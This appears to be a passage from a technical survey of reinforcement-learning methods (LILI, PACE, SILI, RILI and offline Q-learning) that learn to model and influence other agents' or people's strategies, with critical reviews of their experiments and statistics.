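In the experiments, LILI often settled for Stravinsky. Raising γ didn't solve this, because LILI's training became unstable as γ approached 1. Kim and colleagues' method, FURTHER, consistently reached Bach. It maximises the long-run average reward per step, so a temporary loss has no weight. LILI still did better than a multi-agent version of soft actor-critic that ignores the other player's learning. Accounting for that learning therefore helped, even though Xie and colleagues had warned that LILI might not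 suit learning opponents.

*Fast Peer Adaptation with Context-aware Exploration* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2024) tested LILI in games where the last interaction reveals little. The paper's own method, PACE, keeps a record of all recent episodes with the same partner. During training it receives an extra reward for behaviour that makes the partner easy to identify. The table compares PACE with LILI and with a recurrent policy that remembers past episodes but has no separate model of the partner.

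| Method | Kuhn poker, average reward | Overcooked, success rate | Predator-prey, average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oracle | 0.077 | 1.0 | −2.82 |
| PACE | 0.047 | 0.553 | −3.93 |
| LILI | 0.025 | 0.090 | −4.71 |
| Recurrent policy | 0.012 | 0.111 | −4.73 |

LILI did about as well as the recurrent policy in all three games, and its lead in poker was smaller than the variation between the recurrent policy's training runs. The original baselines left open whether LILI's encoder and decoder improve on plain memory, and in these games they added little or nothing.

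LILI's encoder receives only the last interaction, which isn't always enough to identify an opponent's strategy. In poker, a single hand can't reliably distinguish a player who bluffs 60% of the time from one who bluffs 10% of the time. By contrast, one interaction is enough to determine a target's position on a circle.

In the Overcooked test, the partner serves only its favourite of nine recipes, and a wall hides much of what it does. The ego agent can find out which ingredients the partner uses by walking to another part of the kitchen, but the detour brings no immediate reward. LILI succeeds about as often as an agent that guesses among the nine recipes. When Ma and colleagues plotted LILI's embeddings, those from different partners were mixed together with no visible pattern.

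In theory, the long return should be enough to make the detour worthwhile, just as it made off-centre blocks worthwhile in air hockey. But a hockey player often meets the puck off-centre by accident and benefits on the next shot. Here the agent has to make the detour, work out the recipe and cook it before it benefits. PACE also maximises its return over several episodes, yet its success rate fell from 0.553 to 0.173 without the extra reward for identifying partners.

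## SILI: rewarding an agent for keeping the other's strategy stable

Wang and colleagues proposed SILI (Stable Influencing of Latent Intent), which adds a reward for keeping the other agent's strategy the same from one interaction to the next. PACE's extra reward, by contrast, encourages an agent to find out which partner it has. SILI keeps LILI's encoder and decoder but changes the reward that the policy maximises.

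Wang and colleagues accept that an agent with an accurate model of how the other agent changes should use it to maximise long-term reward, but they argue that learning such a model, along with a response to every strategy, takes too much data. If the agent gets the other agent to settle on a single strategy, it has only one response to learn.

The example in the SILI paper is beach volleyball. When the ball drops between two teammates, it isn't clear who should dive for it. One player can step back every time, so that the teammate learns to take those balls. This is much easier than learning how the teammate's choice depends on earlier rallies.

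One of SILI's test games shows roughly how much less an agent has to learn if it keeps the other's strategy stable. A target hides at one of eight points on a circle, and its next position depends on its current one and on whether the agent finished inside or outside the circle. The agent therefore has 16 transitions and eight responses to learn, but only one of each if it keeps the target in place. The real reduction is smaller, because the 16 transitions follow a common pattern that a network can learn. SILI also has to train an encoder good enough to detect when the strategy changes.

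### The stability reward

Two consecutive strategies are pairwise ε-stable if

d(z^(i+1), z^i) < ε,

where d is a measure of distance between strategies and ε is a threshold. The agent has stabilised the other agent if every consecutive pair meets this condition from some interaction onwards. The definition permits slow drift, since many steps smaller than ε can add up to a large change.

SILI never observes the true strategies, so it uses the encoder's predictions of them:

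R_stable = −d(z^i, z^(i−1)),

R_total = (1 − β) · R_task + β · R_stable.

R_task is the ordinary reward from the task, and β, between 0 and 1, sets how much stability counts.

When interaction i begins, z^i and z^(i−1) are already fixed, so the agent's actions during that interaction cannot change its current stability reward. They affect z^(i+1), and therefore the stability reward in the next interaction. As in LILI, the policy maximises a return over many interactions, so it can learn from this delayed effect.

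The delay also explains why the policy takes two latents, π(a | s, z^i, z^(i−1)). If the target is now at the top of the circle, the agent receives a penalty if the target has just arrived there and none if it was already there. A critic given only z^i could not predict the penalty.

The stability reward depends on the encoder's output, so the agent would earn the full reward if the encoder gave every strategy the same z, even if the other agent's strategy kept changing. Training the encoder together with the decoder discourages this.

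Wang and colleagues tried both continuous and discrete latents. With continuous latents, d is the straight-line distance between two vectors. With discrete latents, the encoder assigns each strategy to one of a fixed number of categories, and the stability reward is 0 if the category stays the same and −1 if it changes. The discrete version gave a more consistent signal. In several environments, the distances between continuous latents were noisy enough to hinder learning.

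The paper's explanation is that it is easier to tell whether two strategies are the same kind than to measure how far apart they are. Suppose the other agent's strategy stays the same, but the encoder outputs 0.50 after one interaction and 0.58 after the next because the ego agent took a different path. The continuous reward then includes a mistaken penalty of 0.08, while a discrete encoder would probably put both interactions in the same category. Training the decoder also doesn't fix the scale of a continuous latent space. If the encoder doubled every distance, the decoder could adjust and predict just as well, but the stability penalty would double.

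Discrete latents also have drawbacks. A small change of strategy counts as much as a large one, and the designer has to choose the number of categories. In the game with eight targets, Wang and colleagues set this number higher than necessary, but SILI still learned to hold the target still.

### How β changes what the agent prefers

Suppose a partner switches among strategies A, B and C after every interaction, in an order the agent hasn't learned. Matching the partner's strategy earns a task reward of 0.9, and the agent guesses correctly half the time. The agent can also take a stabilising action that moves the partner to strategy D and keeps it there. The best response to D earns 0.6, but the agent earns only 0.2 until it learns that response. The table gives average rewards per interaction.

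| What the agent does | Task reward | Stability reward | Total, β = 0 | Total, β = 0.1 | Total, β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guesses among A, B and C | 0.45 | −1 | 0.45 | 0.305 | −0.275 |
| Holds D, response not yet learned | 0.2 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.18 | 0.1 |
| Holds D, response learned | 0.6 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.54 | 0.3 |
| Predicts A, B and C perfectly | 0.9 | −1 | 0.9 | 0.71 | −0.05 |

With β = 0, the agent has the same reward as in LILI. Its first attempts at holding D lower that reward from 0.45 to 0.2, so it is likely to stop trying before it learns to get 0.6. Once β exceeds 0.2, holding D is better from the start, and the agent keeps doing it long enough to learn the response.

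The agent will give up as much as β/(1 − β) of task reward to avoid one change of strategy. That is 0.25 at β = 0.2, 1 at β = 0.5 and 4 at β = 0.8. If β is too high, the agent gains little by doing the task. At β = 0.95, learning the response to D raises the total only from 0.01 to 0.03.

Wang and colleagues found the same pattern when they varied β in a circle game with three targets. The agent learned to hold the target still only when β was at least 0.4, and its task reward was highest when β was between 0.4 and 0.8. This is the most direct evidence that the stability reward itself makes the difference, although it comes from one game. The best range depends on the size of the task reward, so it may differ in other tasks. The main experiments used β = 0.5. Wang and colleagues also report that changing β gradually during training removes the need to tune it, since the agent can learn to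 stabilise its partner first and then concentrate on the task.

### Seven tasks, each with a way to stabilise

All seven tasks are simulated, and in each one the other agent follows a scripted rule.

| Task | What the other agent chooses | What makes it settle |
|---|---|---|
| Circle (3 Goals) | One of three hiding places | The ego agent finishes outside the circle |
| Circle (8 Goals) | One of eight hiding places | The same |
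| Circle (Continuous) | Any point on the circle | The same |
| Circle (Unequal) | Two hiding places near the start or one farther away | The same, but only the far one is stable |
| Driving | Which lane to merge into | The ego agent moves to the left lane early |
| Sawyer-Reach | One of three goals on a table | The robot arm finishes above a set height |
| Detour Speaker-Listener | A code for naming three goals | The ego agent passes close to the speaker |

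The circle games differ from LILI's Point Mass in one important respect: finishing outside the circle can make the target stay where it is.

SILI's task reward was comparable to the oracle's in every task, though the paper shows this only in learning curves. In Driving, SILI was the only method that learned to avoid all collisions. The baselines included plain soft actor-critic, LILI and SMiRL, which rewards an agent for reaching states similar to those it has already seen. SMiRL often failed to stabilise the other agent consistently. Its reward can be high even when the partner's strategy is unstable, because a partner who switches unpredictably between three familiar strategies still produces mostly familiar states.

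Circle (Unequal) tests whether an agent will choose a more distant target because it stays still. The baselines kept chasing the two nearby targets, while SILI settled on the distant one and earned more. The distant target was better for agents that hadn't learned to predict the nearby ones, but it isn't necessarily the best choice, since an agent that could predict them perfectly would have less distance to travel.

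In Detour Speaker-Listener, the speaker knows which of three places the ego agent should go to and sends it a message, using a code that matches messages to places. If the ego agent has passed close to the speaker, the speaker keeps its current code. Otherwise it may switch codes, even partway through an interaction. With three messages, one for each place, there would be six possible codes and 18 combinations of code and message to learn, compared with only three if the code stays fixed.

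SILI learned to make the detour by about interaction 250 and then learned the code. LILI began to stabilise the speaker at about interaction 1,250, but its task reward fell and it soon stopped doing so, as the agent with β = 0 would in the invented example. Keeping a partner's strategy fixed can help more than knowing it. SILI outperformed even the oracle, which could see the speaker's current code but still had to learn what every message meant in every code.

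This result supports the stability reward but doesn't test the learning of latent strategies, because SILI didn't learn any in this task. Instead, the simulator gave it a signal at each step indicating whether the speaker's code had changed.

A more general weakness is that Wang and colleagues built a stabilising action into every partner's rule. In most of the tasks, the agent also gives up little reward by taking that action. For example, it can stop just outside the circle and still be very close to the target. The experiments show that SILI can find such an action and benefit from it, but not how often real partners offer one.

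Partners who follow different rules are harder to stabilise. In the circle game with four switching rules from *Learning Latent Representations to Co-Adapt to Humans*, SILI did about as poorly as LILI. Finishing inside the circle keeps the target still under one rule but makes it move clockwise under another, so no single habit could stabilise both. SILI also did poorly with people, failing to steer them in a tower-building study in *RILI* (Parekh, Habibian and Losey, 2022).

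### When stabilising costs nothing

Wang and colleagues give a condition under which stabilising should not reduce the task reward in the long run. There must be a strategy z*, at which the agent can hold its partner, such that

V*(s₁, z*) ≥ V*(s₁, z) for every other strategy z.

Here V*(s₁, z) is the most task reward the agent can expect from its starting state s₁ when the partner uses strategy z. The condition requires that the partner strategy the agent can keep stable be at least as good for the agent as any other. Most of the paper's tasks meet this condition because all the partner's strategies are equally good for the agent.

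The invented partner above breaks it, since D is worth 0.6 and the other strategies are worth 0.9. An agent with β = 0.5 prefers to keep the partner on D even if it could predict A, B and C perfectly, so it loses 0.3 per interaction for as long as it plays. Lowering β below about 0.23 would remove this preference. But an agent that has spent a long time with D has no recent experience of the other strategies, so it might never discover that it could do better.

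Stabilising the partner's strategy is a mistake here only if the agent could eventually predict the partner correctly more than two thirds of the time. SILI's advantage is greatest when data are scarce or the partner's rule is complicated.

The condition also leaves out the reward an agent may lose by keeping its partner's strategy stable. Suppose all four strategies are worth 0.9, so the condition is met, but keeping the partner on D requires a detour that reduces the agent's reward by 0.2 in every interaction. The agent then gets 0.7 by stabilising, compared with 0.9 by predicting perfectly.

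### Partners who have to keep changing

Some partners can't be stable, such as the robot striker that Xie and colleagues used in air hockey, which never aims at the same place twice in a row. If a discrete encoder correctly gave each of the striker's three aims its own category, the stability reward would be −1 after every shot, whatever the blocker did. A constant penalty provides no guidance, so SILI would have to learn from the task reward alone, as LILI does. Continuous latents could be worse, because they could reward the blocker for whichever changes of aim the encoder happened to represent as small.

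The alternation that suits the blocker best is predictable, but pairwise stability penalises it as heavily as random switching. Wang and colleagues suggest measuring the average change over several interactions in future work, which would penalise regular alternation too. A partner is easy to learn about when its next strategy is predictable, even if that strategy differs from the last one. Kim and colleagues' theory allows for this, since learning agents can settle into a repeating cycle of policies, and a fixed policy is a cycle of length one.

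An opponent may also have good reason to keep changing its strategy. In matching pennies, which Kim and colleagues used as a test, one player wins if two coins show the same side and the other wins if they differ. An opponent that always showed heads would soon lose every round, so any opponent that learns from its losses will change.

For similar reasons, *Learning Latent Representations to Co-Adapt to Humans* compared its method with LILI but left SILI out of its studies with people. In one study, a game of tag, people chose new hiding places to evade the agent. LILI had also outperformed SILI in pilot tests with simulated people.

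A partner may be changing slowly even while their strategy stays the same. Sagheb and colleagues represent this slower change with φ. In *Belief-Aware Influence and Trust (BAIT)* (2026), the slow variable is a person's belief about the robot, which affects their actions only through their current strategy. A stability measure based only on the strategy z would therefore miss a change in belief until the strategy changed too.

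## RILI: influencing people who react in different ways

LILI and SILI can handle a partner who keeps changing strategy, but only if every partner changes it by the same rule, because both methods learn a single version of the strategy dynamics, f, from all their stored interactions. Sagar Parekh and Dylan Losey question the assumption of a shared rule in *Learning Latent Representations to Co-Adapt to Humans*. In their main example, a person and a robot each add a coloured block to a tower, and the robot earns more for choosing the same block as the person. If the robot picks green, a collaborative person may pick green next time, a competitive person may avoid it, and someone else may work along the row, ignoring the robot.

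LILI's encoder could receive the same record from all three people. It would then predict the same next strategy for each, perhaps a compromise that is wrong for all of them.

Parekh and Losey replace the single rule with a family of rules:

z^(i+1) = f_p(z^i, τ^i),

where p identifies the rule that the other agent is currently using. It can change because the robot has met a new person or because the same person has started to react differently. The robot doesn't know which rule applies or when it changes. The method that infers p is called RILI (Robustly Influencing Latent Intent).

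### How RILI predicts the next strategy

RILI breaks the prediction into steps that LILI's encoder performs all at once. A strategy encoder, E_z, reads the record of an interaction and outputs the strategy that the other agent has just followed:

z^i = E_z(τ^i).

It is trained through a decoder D, which predicts the reward at every step from z^i and the robot's own states and actions, ξ^i. LILI's decoder also predicts the robot's next states, but RILI's predicts only rewards.

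A dynamics encoder, E_p, then reads the last m strategies and outputs a code for the rule that connects them:

p = E_p(z^i, z^(i−1), …, z^(i−m+1)).

Parekh and Losey set m to 4. If a target on a circle was at angles of 0.3, 0.8, 1.3 and 1.8 radians in its last four interactions, it moved 0.5 radians each time, so p should represent a step of that size.

A predictor, F, combines the code with the latest interaction to estimate the next strategy:

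ẑ^(i+1) = F(p, z^i, τ^i).

In the example, the estimate should correspond to an angle of 2.3. RILI trains this prediction with the same decoder, which now has to reproduce the rewards of the next interaction from the predicted strategy. The total loss is

L = ‖r^i − D(ξ^i, z^i)‖ + ‖r^(i+1) − D(ξ^(i+1), ẑ^(i+1))‖ + KL(N(μ, σ) ‖ N(0, I)),

where r^i lists the rewards of interaction i. The dynamics encoder and the predictor each output a mean μ and a standard deviation σ instead of a single value, and the last term is the same kind of penalty that GAMMA's autoencoder uses.

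The policy, π(a | s, z, p, σ), receives the state s, the predicted strategy z, the code p for the rule and the model's uncertainty σ. As in LILI, soft actor-critic trains the policy to maximise reward over many interactions. The policy needs p to influence people because the same action can attract one person and repel another.

The uncertainty σ helps the robot decide when to hedge. Suppose five blocks stand in a row and the robot thinks the person will choose the leftmost one, with the other four equally likely if it is wrong. If the robot is less than about 43% sure, reaching for the middle block brings it closer to the person's choice, on average, than reaching for the leftmost one.

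A possible weakness of the dynamics encoder is that it receives only the other agent's strategies, not the robot's actions. Someone who picks red, then purple, then orange may be moving along the row or moving away from the robot's choices, and only the robot's actions would distinguish the two. Parekh and Losey leave these actions out because z^i already summarizes the entire record. But the decoder receives the robot's actions separately, so its training doesn't require z^i to contain them. Parekh and Losey report that the simplification works well in their experiments, so z^i may still retain enough of this information.

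### Tests with simulated partners

In the circle game with four switching rules, where LILI and SILI did poorly, RILI earned about as much as an oracle that could see the target. It also learned LILI's original trick of trapping the target near its own starting point. RILI matched the oracle again in a harder version with random step sizes, where the target used about 300 step sizes over 30,000 interactions.

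Parekh and Losey then froze the networks and brought back the first five step sizes. RILI still did well, which they interpret as remembering old partners. But with 300 random step sizes, the average gap between neighbouring values is only 0.02 radians, so RILI had probably encountered step sizes close to the first five much more recently, which makes this a weaker test of memory.

For a better test of unfamiliar partners, Parekh and Losey asked online participants how they would evade the agent and grouped the answers into four rules, such as moving to the point directly opposite the agent's last position. All the methods did worse at first with partners that followed these rules. Over 1,000 interactions, which is a long time for a person to wait, RILI returned to the oracle's level, while LILI and SILI returned to the level of plain soft actor-critic.

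RILI also depends on the rule staying the same long enough to be identified. If 1% of interactions are followed by a rule change, about 3% of predictions rely on a history that mixes two rules. If 20% are, about half of predictions do. RILI's reward fell as changes became more frequent, but it remained higher than the other methods'. In a more complex task, where a robot arm had to reach three of eight blocks in the right order, RILI outperformed the other methods but had still not matched the oracle after 50,000 interactions.

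### What the bound guarantees

Having trained with some people, a designer would like to know how well the robot will do with others. Parekh and Losey address this with a PAC-Bayes bound, a type of result from learning theory that limits how much worse a system can do on new cases than on the cases it has seen. They scale the cost of an interaction, which is its negative reward, to lie between 0 and 1. With probability at least 1 − δ,

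C_new ≤ C_met + √[ (KL + ln(2√N / δ)) / (2N) ].

C_met is the robot's average cost with the N reaction rules it has met, and C_new is its average cost over everyone it could meet. KL measures how far the learned distribution over z and p has moved from a standard bell curve. The robot's average performance with new people is unlikely to fall more than a certain margin below its performance so far. The margin shrinks as the robot meets more people and grows with the amount of detail in its latent codes.

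With δ = 0.05, the margin is as follows.

| Rules met, N | Margin if KL = 0 | Margin if KL = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.49 | 0.86 |
| 40 | 0.26 | 0.44 |
| 1,000 | 0.06 | 0.09 |

These are large margins on a scale from 0 to 1. Parekh and Losey trained RILI with 10, 20, 30 or 40 step sizes in the circle game and tested it with 1,000 new step sizes. Its cost stayed below the bound each time, but a bound this loose is easy to satisfy.

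The guarantee assumes that new people come from the same distribution as those the robot has already met, so a robot that has met only students at one university has no guarantee with factory workers. The guarantee is also a bound on the average over a population, so the robot may still fail badly with a particular person. It applies only once the robot has stopped learning.

The derivation has another problem. The underlying theorem lets the distribution over z and p depend on the people in the sample, but it requires a cost function fixed beforehand. In RILI, the cost of acting on a given z and p depends on the policy, which was trained with the same N people, and the KL term doesn't account for that training. The formula is therefore better read as a guide to how performance should improve with N than as a strict guarantee.

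A designer who wants a strict guarantee could freeze the robot's policy and measure its average cost with N new people. Hoeffding's inequality then gives a margin of √(ln(1/δ) / (2N)), or about 0.19 for 40 people. The guarantee assumes that later users resemble the test group.

### Playing tag with 22 people

In the first study with people, 22 participants from Virginia Tech played a version of the circle game on a computer. In each round, the participant clicked a hiding place on a circle of radius 1. The agent, which couldn't see the participant, always started halfway between the centre and the top and had ten steps to get as close as possible. The participant then saw where the agent had finished and chose the next hiding place.

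Everyone played against both LILI and RILI, in balanced order. Each method began with no training and played 15,000 rounds in total, about 680 per participant. RILI caught people 37% more often than LILI, where a catch meant finishing within half a radius of the person. Catch rate alone can understate how well a cautious agent does, since an agent that always went to the centre would finish exactly one radius away and never catch anyone. But RILI also finished closer to people on average, so riskier guesses don't fully explain its advantage.

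Parekh and Losey tested the difference in catches with a Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which ranks the differences between paired results and checks whether they mostly favour one side. They report Z = −12.8. With n pairs and no ties, the most extreme value possible is

Z_max = √[ 3n(n + 1) / (2(2n + 1)) ],

which is reached only if every pair favours the same method. For 22 pairs it is about 4.1. A value of 12.8 requires at least 219 pairs, so the test must have counted individual rounds, or groups of rounds, as if they were independent. They aren't, since one person's habits affect hundreds of rounds in a row. The reported p-value, below 0.001, therefore overstates the evidence.

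Testing one result per participant would fix only part of this. Neither agent's learning was reset between participants, so the last participant faced an agent that had trained on the previous 21. Each method therefore had, in effect, a single training run. Reinforcement learning often gives different results when researchers repeat the same training, which is why the simulations used three runs per method. The study can't show how much of the 37% came from RILI's design rather than chance differences between runs.

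The evidence for influence is weaker still. The agent started in the upper half of the circle, so it earned more when people hid there. Over the last 1,000 rounds, people hid in the upper half significantly more often with RILI than with LILI (Z = −6.16). But each person played about 680 rounds, so those 1,000 came from only one or two people. Successive hiding places were also closely related, because people could move at most a quarter of the way round the circle at a time. The result is consistent with influence, but one person's change of habit between the two sessions could also have produced it.

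Parekh and Losey had to limit people's movement to get more varied reactions, because everyone in their initial trials ran to the point directly opposite the agent. Three of the four rules from the online survey also amount to moving to the far side. People therefore reacted much more uniformly in this game than the argument for RILI assumes. LILI might have done better without the limit, since a single rule would have described most people.

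### Choosing the same block as a person

In the second study, 11 new participants sat across a table from a robot arm, each side with the same five coloured blocks. The participant chose a block, and then the robot chose one without seeing the participant's choice. The robot's reward was higher the closer it came to the participant's block. It also got a bonus if the participant had chosen the block on their far right, which was the easiest for the robot to reach.

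Both methods had trained for 10,000 interactions with a simulated person who switched between three rules: avoiding the robot's last choice, copying it, or cycling through the blocks. Each participant then completed 30 interactions with each method. RILI matched the block more often than LILI for 10 of the 11 participants.

LILI chose the middle block 86.7% of the time, although the people playing with it chose that block only 33.6% of the time. Choosing the middle is sensible for a robot that can't predict the person, because it keeps the average distance low, but it makes LILI look worse on the number of matches than on the reward it was trained to maximise. RILI chose the middle block 24% of the time and the people playing with it 22%. Similar frequencies alone don't show good prediction, since a robot could choose each block as often as people do and still pick the wrong one every time,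 so the relevant evidence is the number of matches.

The statistics have the same flaw as in the tag study. The reported Z is −3.93, but with 11 pairs its magnitude cannot exceed about 2.9. The individual participants' results still support the conclusion without that test. If the two methods were equally good, a split at least as uneven as 10 to 1 would occur only about 1.2% of the time.

That suggests that RILI can anticipate people, but it doesn't show that RILI can influence them. An influential robot should have drawn people to the block on their far right, but Parekh and Losey report no such effect. With RILI, people chose one of the two end blocks 41% of the time, about what random choice would give.

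The clearest sign of influence came from LILI. Two participants had decided to copy the robot's last choice, and since LILI nearly always took the middle block, they settled on it too. By rarely changing its own choice, LILI had kept its partners' strategy stable, as SILI is designed to do. These were LILI's best results, although RILI still matched the same two people more often.

The participants also behaved more consistently than people normally would, because the researchers asked them to decide on a pattern, keep to it throughout and not choose at random. This made the pattern easier to infer from four interactions, but it also largely removed the changes in each person's behavior that RILI was supposed to handle.

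The one participant who did better with LILI used different patterns with the two robots. This person cycled through the blocks with LILI, as the simulated person sometimes had, but started at the ends and worked inwards with RILI, a pattern absent from the training. This is only one case, but it suggests that much of RILI's success within 30 interactions came from recognising familiar rules. Parekh and Losey recommend training with more varied simulated partners, such as those from fictitious co-play.

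### Steering people towards a particular tower

The earlier conference study by Parekh and colleagues tested influence more directly. A robot arm pushed four blocks to different distances from a participant, who then built a tower from them. The robot's goal was a particular tower, but it couldn't tell the participant which one. Someone who builds from the bottom up and takes the nearest block first will put that block at the bottom, so the robot needs to order the blocks to suit how that person builds.

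This version of RILI had no separate code p. Instead, a recurrent network predicted the strategy directly from the last four interactions. For new partners, the researchers added RILI-Transfer, which freezes the policy and continues to train only the encoder and decoder. The robot then selects 10 to 80 varied movements from its past experience, predicts the reward for each with the current partner, and carries out the one with the highest predicted reward. In simulation, RILI-Transfer adapted to a new partner faster than retraining everything or starting from scratch.

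The study compared RILI-Transfer with SILI. Each of 18 participants worked with one of them for 35 interactions. The researchers again worried that everyone would react alike, this time by building from the bottom up, so they told six people to build from the top down, six from the middle out and six from the ends in. Both robots had trained with simulated people who built from the top down or the middle out, but not with any who built from the ends in.

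RILI-Transfer reached higher rewards in all three groups. It spaced the blocks out, so people took them in the intended order. SILI often left all four blocks at similar distances, so the "nearest first" rule gave people little guidance and they built more or less random towers.

The reported statistic for the last five interactions is F(1, 88) = 72.06. The 88 degrees of freedom come from 18 people times five interactions, minus 2, so this test also treated one person's interactions as independent. In this case the conclusion still holds, because comparing one average per person would give an F of at least 72.06 × 16/88, or 13.1. F would equal 13.1 if each person's five results were identical, and any variation within people would raise it. With 16 degrees of freedom, an F of 13.1 corresponds to a p-value of about 0.002.

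The study is therefore reasonably good evidence that this robot could steer people better than the SILI robot, but it has two main limits. First, the participants followed assigned rules, so the robot had to identify an instruction rather than a reaction that someone had developed on their own. Second, each person responded to the blocks within the same interaction, before the robot received its reward. The robot only had to learn which arrangement led to which tower. It never had to accept a loss now to change the person's strategy later, as LILI did when it blocked the puck off-centre.

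### Later work with people

RILI's code p describes how people react to a robot, but not what they expect it to do. In *Using High-Level Patterns to Estimate How Humans Predict a Robot will Behave*, Parekh, Bramblett and colleagues (2024) tried to model those expectations. Their encoder assigns the recent movements of both agents to one of a small number of codes, which often correspond to recognisable patterns such as merging or staying in lane. Three two-valued channels, for instance, give eight codes. The decoder turns the code and the current positions into a rough forecast of the robot's next actions. The robot already has its own plan, so the forecast is useful only as an estimate of what a person thinks it will do. In a driving task and an obstacle course, participants' predictions were closer to these forecasts than to those of the baselines.

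In 2025, Sagheb and colleagues tested a different limitation of RILI, which is that it doesn't learn how the robot's behaviour might change the person's rule. Their own planner considers such changes in advance. They compared the two in three tasks, each with 50 simulated people and 100 interactions per person, and the planner influenced the simulated people significantly more often in all three. When a rule changed, RILI had to work out the new one from scratch. The test favoured the planner, because the simulated people's rules changed in response to the robot, which is the case the planner was designed for.

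Sagheb and colleagues also ran studies with people, and *Belief-Aware Influence and Trust (BAIT)* did so in 2026 with 30 drivers. Those studies address whether influence lasts and whether people find it acceptable. They tested planners with explicit models of the person, not RILI, so they don't show whether RILI would keep its advantage with people who are free to react as they like.

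## Steering people's strategies from recorded human play

RILI learned to play tag by practising on people, which is tolerable in a game. A car that learned how drivers respond to it cutting in this way would have to cut in badly many times. A simulator avoids the danger, but it needs a realistic model of how people react, which is hard to build. In *Learning to Influence Human Behavior with Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Hong, Dragan and Levine (2023) trained an agent only on recordings of people playing Overcooked with one another. They wanted the agent to influence its partner in ways that raise their shared score.

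### Learning from a fixed set of recordings

Offline reinforcement learning starts from stored steps. Each consists of a state s, the action a that a player took, the reward r and the next state s'. The agent can't try anything itself until training is over. It learns Q(s, a), the long-run value of an action, by repeatedly moving each estimate towards

r + γ · max Q(s', a'),

where the maximum runs over the actions a' available in the next state.

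Hong and colleagues use "stitching" to mean combining parts of different recordings into behavior that no single recording shows from start to finish. Suppose that in one recording a cook puts a plate on the counter near their partner, then picks it up again. In another, a plate is already there, the first cook goes for ingredients, and ten steps later the partner uses the plate to serve a soup for a reward of 40. With the paper's discount factor of 0.99, going for ingredients while the plate is there has a value of about 36. The update then passes nearly all of this value back to putting the plate down, although the cook in the first recording gained nothing from doing so. An agent trained this way would put the plate down and go for ingredients.

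Stitching works only if the two recordings pass through the same state, or through states that the network treats alike. Hong and colleagues made this easier by describing each state with 64 hand-designed features, mostly the positions of objects and the other player relative to the agent.

The maximum in the update causes a problem. If the network overestimates an action that nobody took, the maximum selects it and the error spreads to earlier states. An ordinary learner would try the action and find out, but an offline learner can't. Hong and colleagues therefore used conservative Q-learning, which adds a penalty to the training loss:

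α · [ log Σ exp Q(s, a) − Q(s, a_rec) ].

The sum runs over all actions, a_rec is the recorded one, and α sets the strength of the penalty. If the recorded action has a value of 10, an untried one has 12 and the rest are far lower, the bracket equals 2.13. Lowering the untried action to 8 reduces it to 0.13. The agent therefore stays close to what people did in similar situations, but it can combine those actions in a new order. It is unlikely to discover a way of influencing people that depends on moves missing from the recordings.

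### Getting a partner to serve the soup

The first experiments used two kitchens, each with a bonus revealed only to the agent. In Asymmetric Advantages, a soup earned double if the human delivered it. In Forced Coordination, a soup earned double if it contained only tomatoes.

For each kitchen, the researchers recorded 20 ordinary games of 1,200 steps. They added five games in which one player, without the partner knowing, earned a small extra reward for moving ingredients to counters. Before training, they replaced the recorded rewards with those of the task the agent would face.

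Ten people then played with the trained agents. Each method played 30 games of 400 steps in each kitchen. One baseline imitated all the recorded games, and another imitated only the ten highest-scoring ones. A third practised with another AI instead of using the recordings, according to Science News Explores' *AI learned how to influence humans by watching a video game*. Teams with the offline agent averaged 220 points when human deliveries counted double, about 50% more than with the next best method. They averaged 165 with the tomato bonus, about twice as much as the other teams.

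These scores alone don't measure how much the agent influenced its partner. A team could score 220 whether the human delivered five or six of the 11 soups or the agent delivered all of them. The share of soups that the human delivered would be a more direct measure. Hong and colleagues do describe a game in which the agent leaves a plate beside its partner and goes to fetch the next ingredients. The partner then drops the onion they were carrying and serves the soup. No one in the recordings had used a plate this way.

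This result is less surprising because the five extra games rewarded a player for putting things on counters, which is close to the first half of the plate manoeuvre. The experiment fairly tests whether the algorithm can combine the parts of the manoeuvre, but not whether ordinary recordings would contain those parts. Hong and colleagues acknowledge that their method needs varied human behaviour in the data.

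### From single actions to strategies

An agent doesn't need a model of its partner to leave a plate beside them. The partner's way of reacting stays the same, and the agent creates a situation where that reaction is useful. Redirecting a partner who keeps fetching onions is harder. The agent may need to block the partner's path, but only while the partner is still heading for the onions, since blocking a partner who has already turned to the tomatoes wastes time.

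For this, Hong and colleagues gave the agent a latent strategy z that can change at any step of the game. In LILI, it changes only between interactions. An encoder q reads the recent history h and outputs a distribution over z. Training maximises

log d(s' | s, a, z) − KL(q(z | h) ‖ q_prev(z)),

where d is the decoder's prediction of the next state and q_prev is the encoder's distribution one step earlier. The second term discourages sudden jumps in the estimate. In Overcooked, they simplified the decoder so that it predicts only the partner's action, which the agent can work out by comparing two consecutive states. The policy and the Q-function both take z as an extra input, and conservative Q-learning trains them as before.

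The encoder reads only the last four states, so z is closer to a current intention than to a lasting strategy. Four states can show which ingredient someone is walking towards, but not that they always stop using tomatoes halfway through a game.

The researchers tested this version in two more open kitchens, Counter Circuit and a variant of Asymmetric Advantages, again with double rewards for tomato soup. They recorded 20 new games in each, and this time the players in the agent's role knew about the bonus, while their partners knew they lacked some information. The recordings therefore contained deliberate and fairly successful attempts at influence, and the agent had to learn when to make such attempts.

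The agent that inferred z scored roughly 50% more than the one that saw only the current state. Part of this gain came from memory. A third agent, which received the same history but had no decoder, also did much better than the one without history, though noticeably worse than the one with z. Latent strategies helped more here than in the tests by Ma and colleagues, where LILI only matched plain memory.

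In one game, the agent blocks the onions until its partner turns to the tomatoes, then goes back to its own work. The partner may have changed strategy, or may have taken the only open route. Evidence of a change in strategy would be better if the partner kept choosing tomatoes after the agent moved away.

### Whether influence lasts

People can also learn to resist being influenced. *Towards Robots that Influence Humans over Long-Term Interaction* (Sagheb, Mun and colleagues, 2022) first reported the driving studies in which participants gradually stopped yielding to a robot car. The car modelled each encounter as a Stackelberg game, in which one player commits to a move and the other chooses the best reply. Its reward at each step was −v, where v was the driver's speed, with a penalty for collisions. It modelled the driver as maximising v while staying on the road and avoiding a crash.

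The researchers had participants practise without the car until they reached expert scores, so better driving probably doesn't explain why they yielded less over time. The online participants learned to ignore the car, while those at the simulator learned to anticipate its moves and avoid them.

Sagheb and colleagues tried three ways of making the robot harder to anticipate. The first added random noise to its actions, and the second rewarded it for varying its path. The third rewarded it for keeping people unsure about its aims:

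R_total = R_task + λ · H(b).

Here b is the person's estimated belief about whether the robot cares about avoiding collisions, H is the entropy of that belief, and λ sets how much the entropy counts. The entropy is 0.33 when the person is 90% sure that the robot will avoid them, and reaches its maximum of 0.69 when they are 50% sure. The third method slowed all five types of simulated driver significantly more than the original game or added noise did.

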